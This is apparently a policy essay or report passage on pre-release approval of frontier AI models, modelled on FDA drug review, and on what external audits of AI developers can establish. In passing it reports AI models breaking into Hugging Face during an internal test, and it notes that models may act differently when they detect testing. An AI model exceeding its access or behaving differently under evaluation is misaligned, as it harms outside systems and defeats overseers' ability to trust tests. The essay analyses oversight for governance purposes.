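Congress has been moving towards requiring approval of AI models before sale faster than the tests have improved. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Third Way's *Check before launch* argues for giving the decision to CAISI, which would stop only models with unacceptably high risks.

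On 3 December 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill is stricter than the drug laws in that independent organisations would run the tests, whereas drug companies run their own trials.

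Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI. No statute sets out what a developer must show to get the administration's approval for a new model. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about its unpredictable oversight of new models and its "opaque standards" for judging their risks, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes a similar complaint and cites a July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6.

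### Delay and cost

A standard drug review would take longer than Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5. Supporters of approval can reply that the FDA became much faster with more funding. In 1992, Congress introduced fees for drug companies in return for review deadlines. The typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2025, the FDA announced a pilot that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months.

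However, in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding was correct, reviewers under time pressure approved drugs that they would otherwise have questioned for longer.

If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI under which a developer could release its model even if CAISI had not finished testing it in time. CAISI could not block the release in any case. The institute concludes that such a rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. With CAISI funded at $10 million a year, the rule would bind them very little. If developers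 had to wait instead, they would have a strong reason to support a bigger budget for CAISI, as drug companies have supported fees for the FDA.

Requiring approval could also protect the companies that already lead. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that high compliance costs favour large firms, and suggest lighter requirements for small developers with few users. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would similarly limit its duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do, especially if a small developer uses distillation. A better rule might exempt small companies from fees and paperwork but not from the tests for the worst dangers.

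The same draft offers an alternative to approval. Private auditors would examine models after training, CAISI would have $100 million a year to oversee the auditors, and no federal agency could veto a release (IAPP, *A view from DC*). This would avoid most of the delay but give up the main advantage of the drug system, because a developer with weak evidence could still sell its model. The advocacy group ARI, which wrote to Senate leaders in September with other organisations, also wanted independent audits but insisted on binding safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026).

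### What a model would have to pass

An approval system also needs an endpoint, and money alone will not provide one. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the Institute found in 2024 that evaluations alone are not enough to establish whether products built on AI models are safe. Even defining an accident is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

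Supporters can answer that the FDA did not start with good methods either. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" in 1962, but the FDA did not explain in detail what that meant until 1970. Companies improved their trials because they could not sell drugs otherwise. But researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so the FDA could choose a standard from methods that already worked, while AI testers are still developing theirs.

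A narrower form of approval looks more practical. Officials could name a few things a model must not help people do, such as making a known biological weapon, instead of judging whether it is safe in general. They could then use the drug trial almost unchanged, repeating the industry's test of novices with and without a model but deciding beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure. A failure would be good grounds for refusing approval, but a pass would be weaker evidence than it is for a drug, because testers may not have elicited everything the model can do.

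Approval at release would also come too late for some risks. The FDA first checks a drug before anyone takes it, and the chemical harms nobody while it is in storage. AI models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. To match the FDA's timing, a developer would have to file its plans before its own staff began using a new model, and the regulator would have a fixed period to object.

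## What an audit of a general-purpose AI company can establish

An audit is a lighter check than drug approval. The company can keep selling its products while an outsider examines its claims, and customers, investors and officials decide what to make of the result. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will lack most of what an accountant relies on.

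### How an auditor checks a set of accounts

An accountant who audits a company checks a defined subject, usually one year's financial statements, against published accounting rules. A common rule of thumb is that errors matter only once they total about 5% of the company's profit before tax.

An auditor can't read every invoice, so they check a sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 invoices, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds them all genuine. The auditor can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the invoices are false. This works because the company's books list the invoices, so each one has the same chance of being picked.

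The auditor then signs an opinion and is accountable for it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work, and can fine them or bar them from the job. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. If a company withholds important evidence, the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts.

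An auditor at a frontier developer has no accepted rules to apply. The developer's models have no stated use, so the auditor also has no list of everything people will do with them. It is even hard to define what to audit, because a developer runs many models at once and keeps changing them. There is also no equivalent of the PCAOB to discipline a careless AI auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

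Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) in January 2026, so that readers of an audit would know how far to trust it. Several people in the group work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in seeing more audits. The costs the group gives are its own loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
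|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Several versions of one system, with protections on or off, and a few internal documents, typically for a few weeks | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the paperwork has no glaring gaps | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the paperwork; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, records of compute and decisions, and staff interviews, for months | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
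| High (AAL-3) | Any system, process or decision, including weights and training data, over several years | The company has not hidden a major training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high (AAL-4) | All this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | The company's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

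An auditor who offers limited assurance mostly accepts what the company says about itself. For moderate assurance, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, asks staff how managers really make decisions, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Moderate assurance also looks like the better target for a regulator. An auditor with the access that moderate assurance provides could discover that managers overruled a safety team, or that the company reported only its most favorable test results. The auditor could not learn either fact by testing the public product, and could establish both without an agreed measure of what the model can do.

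At the end of 2025, the best outside reviews provided only limited assurance. Even evaluators with more access than an ordinary customer usually tested a model once and paid little attention to how the company was run. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits to reach this level. They thought moderate assurance might be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Some outsiders have since had more access. AISI read Mythos 5's full reasoning, and METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic in October. But AISI was investigating one incident and METR was examining one question, so neither could vouch for the company as a whole.

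High and very high assurance are not yet feasible, partly because the auditor, like a nuclear inspector, has to establish that the company's account of itself is complete as well as correct. This means finding out how the company used nearly all its computing power.

Secrecy is another obstacle. An auditor needs to examine a developer's most valuable secrets without being able to leak them, and the developer should not see the auditor's test questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that protects both sides by running the test inside secure hardware, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. In principle, a developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for frontier models.

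Brundage and colleagues guessed that high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by the end of that year, if large investments began soon. They were not confident of either date.

### No agreed pass mark

Existing laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy but include few rules about how strict it must be. An auditor can check whether the company followed its policy, but a company with a lax policy will pass this check more easily than one that set strict rules and fell slightly short of one.

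California has tried to fill this gap by referring to standards that don't exist yet. An earlier text of its new law on AI auditors, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited". Accounting has such standards, but for frontier models, Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria that was both generally accepted and detailed enough to use.

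Companies can also game a test they know in advance, as Volkswagen did. Keeping the test questions secret should help, but perhaps not always. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI developers, testers and customers. When the testers kept their questions secret, scores on most tests predicted customers' satisfaction better, but scores on a few predicted it worse. The simulation wasn't a forecast, so these results still need to be checked in the real world.

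Brundage and colleagues propose a standard that sets the aims of an audit and lets auditors change their methods as models change. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it means two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose that an auditor and a developer do agree on a pass mark: the model must not help with a certain kind of cyberattack. The auditor runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to:

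*(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%*

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. The real number could be zero, but the test cannot show that it is.

The auditor would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. If the audit cost $600,000, the top of the range for limited assurance, that would leave 20 cents to run each trial and judge the answer. This might be enough for short answers to simple questions, but not for an agent that works on a task for hours. AISI's comparison in July 2026 had 122 runs across seven models. Even if all 122 had tested one model and none had failed, that model's failure rate could still have been about 2.4%.

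These calculations also assume that the trials resemble real use. An accountant can draw a random sample from the company's list of invoices, but an AI auditor has to guess what people will ask the model in the future. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

Attackers make the problem worse because they deliberately look for failures. If 0.03% of attempts get past a model's protections, someone who makes 10,000 different attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then share the prompt that worked. Auditors therefore have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, which is how companies already test their computer networks. If they find none, readers of the audit need to know how long the auditors searched and how skilled they were.

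### Audits that go out of date

Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 12 weeks. An audit for moderate assurance takes months, so an auditor might well have reported on Mythos 5 after its successor came out.

A product can also change while the model underneath stays the same. The developer might change its standing instructions, give it a new tool, relax a filter or, as with Fable 5, send some questions to a different model. An audit of the earlier version would then describe the current product inaccurately.

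Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. Each certificate would therefore have to list those conditions, such as the model version and the settings of its protections. A certificate could also drop to a lower level after a change until the auditor had checked the system again. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as company culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

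Somebody would still have to decide which changes matter. Accountants have a 5% rule of thumb, but there is no agreed figure for how much more capable a model can become before it needs a new audit. If every small update required a new audit, certificates would hardly ever be valid. If the developer decided, it could leave out the change that mattered most, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Risks outside the audited model

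An auditor can assess one model correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part as if it represented the whole. This usually happens because the auditor examines the company's best-known product while staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an accurate audit of ChatGPT could still have missed the danger.

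Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. A model might refuse a dangerous request but help with each step when someone asks for the steps in separate conversations. Conversely, a dangerous model can pose little risk if its developer controls it tightly enough.

An audit of the product can also mislead about security. A company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the protections the auditor approved. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

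Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company cannot say what its chips were doing last month, it may have poor records or an undisclosed model, and an auditor should try to find out which. This wider scope makes an audit slower and more expensive, and requires skills that few AI testers have.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

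CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Accountants have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. One common safeguard is to treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of an audit firm's fees.

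A specialist AI auditor would struggle to meet that limit because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House agreement, charged them equally and had no other clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

An auditor who is paid the same fee whatever the result can still hope for another contract from the company, so Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors without relying on the audited company.

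Developers also strongly influence what outsiders may publish, and some system cards do not name the outside testers. Under the earlier text of California's AB 1405, auditors give their report to the company they audited. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

There are also very few qualified auditors. A full audit requires knowledge of AI, computer security and company management, and sometimes of biology or chemistry. Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit. Recent employees of a developer could still do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training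 academic researchers, who already have many of the skills and could use the extra income.

Established consultancies could add to the supply of evaluators. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model writes insecure software.

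### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the Accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

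The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. According to Stan, each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will set up an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

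The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards, which they will write themselves. An auditor who starts early could at least criticise a weak draft. But audits have no completion deadline, so a company could meet every date on the list without an auditor having reported anything.

A White House official defended this approach, telling Curi that the companies have the most expertise. They do, but they also have the most to lose from a strict standard.

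### Mandatory audits in the states

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California has begun by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit whether a company has the controls that state law requires. As Xinhua describes them, neither law requires developers to be audited, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent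 audits, assessments* gives the impression that they do.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). These could eventually give auditors rules to check companies against. California is probably right to start with the auditors, because requiring an audit achieves little if a company can hire anyone it likes to do it. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so 2029 is a long time to wait.

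### False assurance, capture and distrust

Critics of audits worry that a weak audit could do more harm than none, because people would stop asking questions. Past failures in financial auditing support this concern. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved those accounts for years. That auditor had clear rules to follow and was checking for money, which is much easier to count than an AI model's dangerous abilities.

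Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the public often expects an audit to rule out fraud when the auditor has promised much less. They propose that every report state its level of assurance and what the auditor did not examine. Many customers will see only the word "audited", though investors and officials may read these details carefully.

Large companies might also turn audits to their advantage. OpenAI supported both of California's bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that they would add to a patchwork of rules. Like the cost of approval, the cost of audits would favour large firms, though few start-ups build frontier models. Legal protection is the more serious concern. Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave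 almost everyone else worse off.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

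METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field point out that few people have ever worked in it, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to testing its models. This explains why such ties are common, but a sceptical official would still want someone else to check the work.

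Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a private non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency can, but the government would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, have a second auditor repeat one, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But most accounting firms still depend on the companies that choose them, and a copy of the PCAOB would not stop AI auditors from depending on the companies they audit.

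The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examined which company. Developers then could not pick a lenient auditor or threaten to drop a harsh one. But the fees would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless the law or its customers required it to take part.

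Whoever ran the clearinghouse would also have considerable power. An administration that distrusted METR could keep it from ever receiving an assignment. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this danger by letting several governments appoint members of the oversight body's board and by drawing many of the members from outside AI and auditing. The new body would still have to write the standards that its auditors apply, whereas accountants had been working on theirs for decades when Congress set up the PCAOB.
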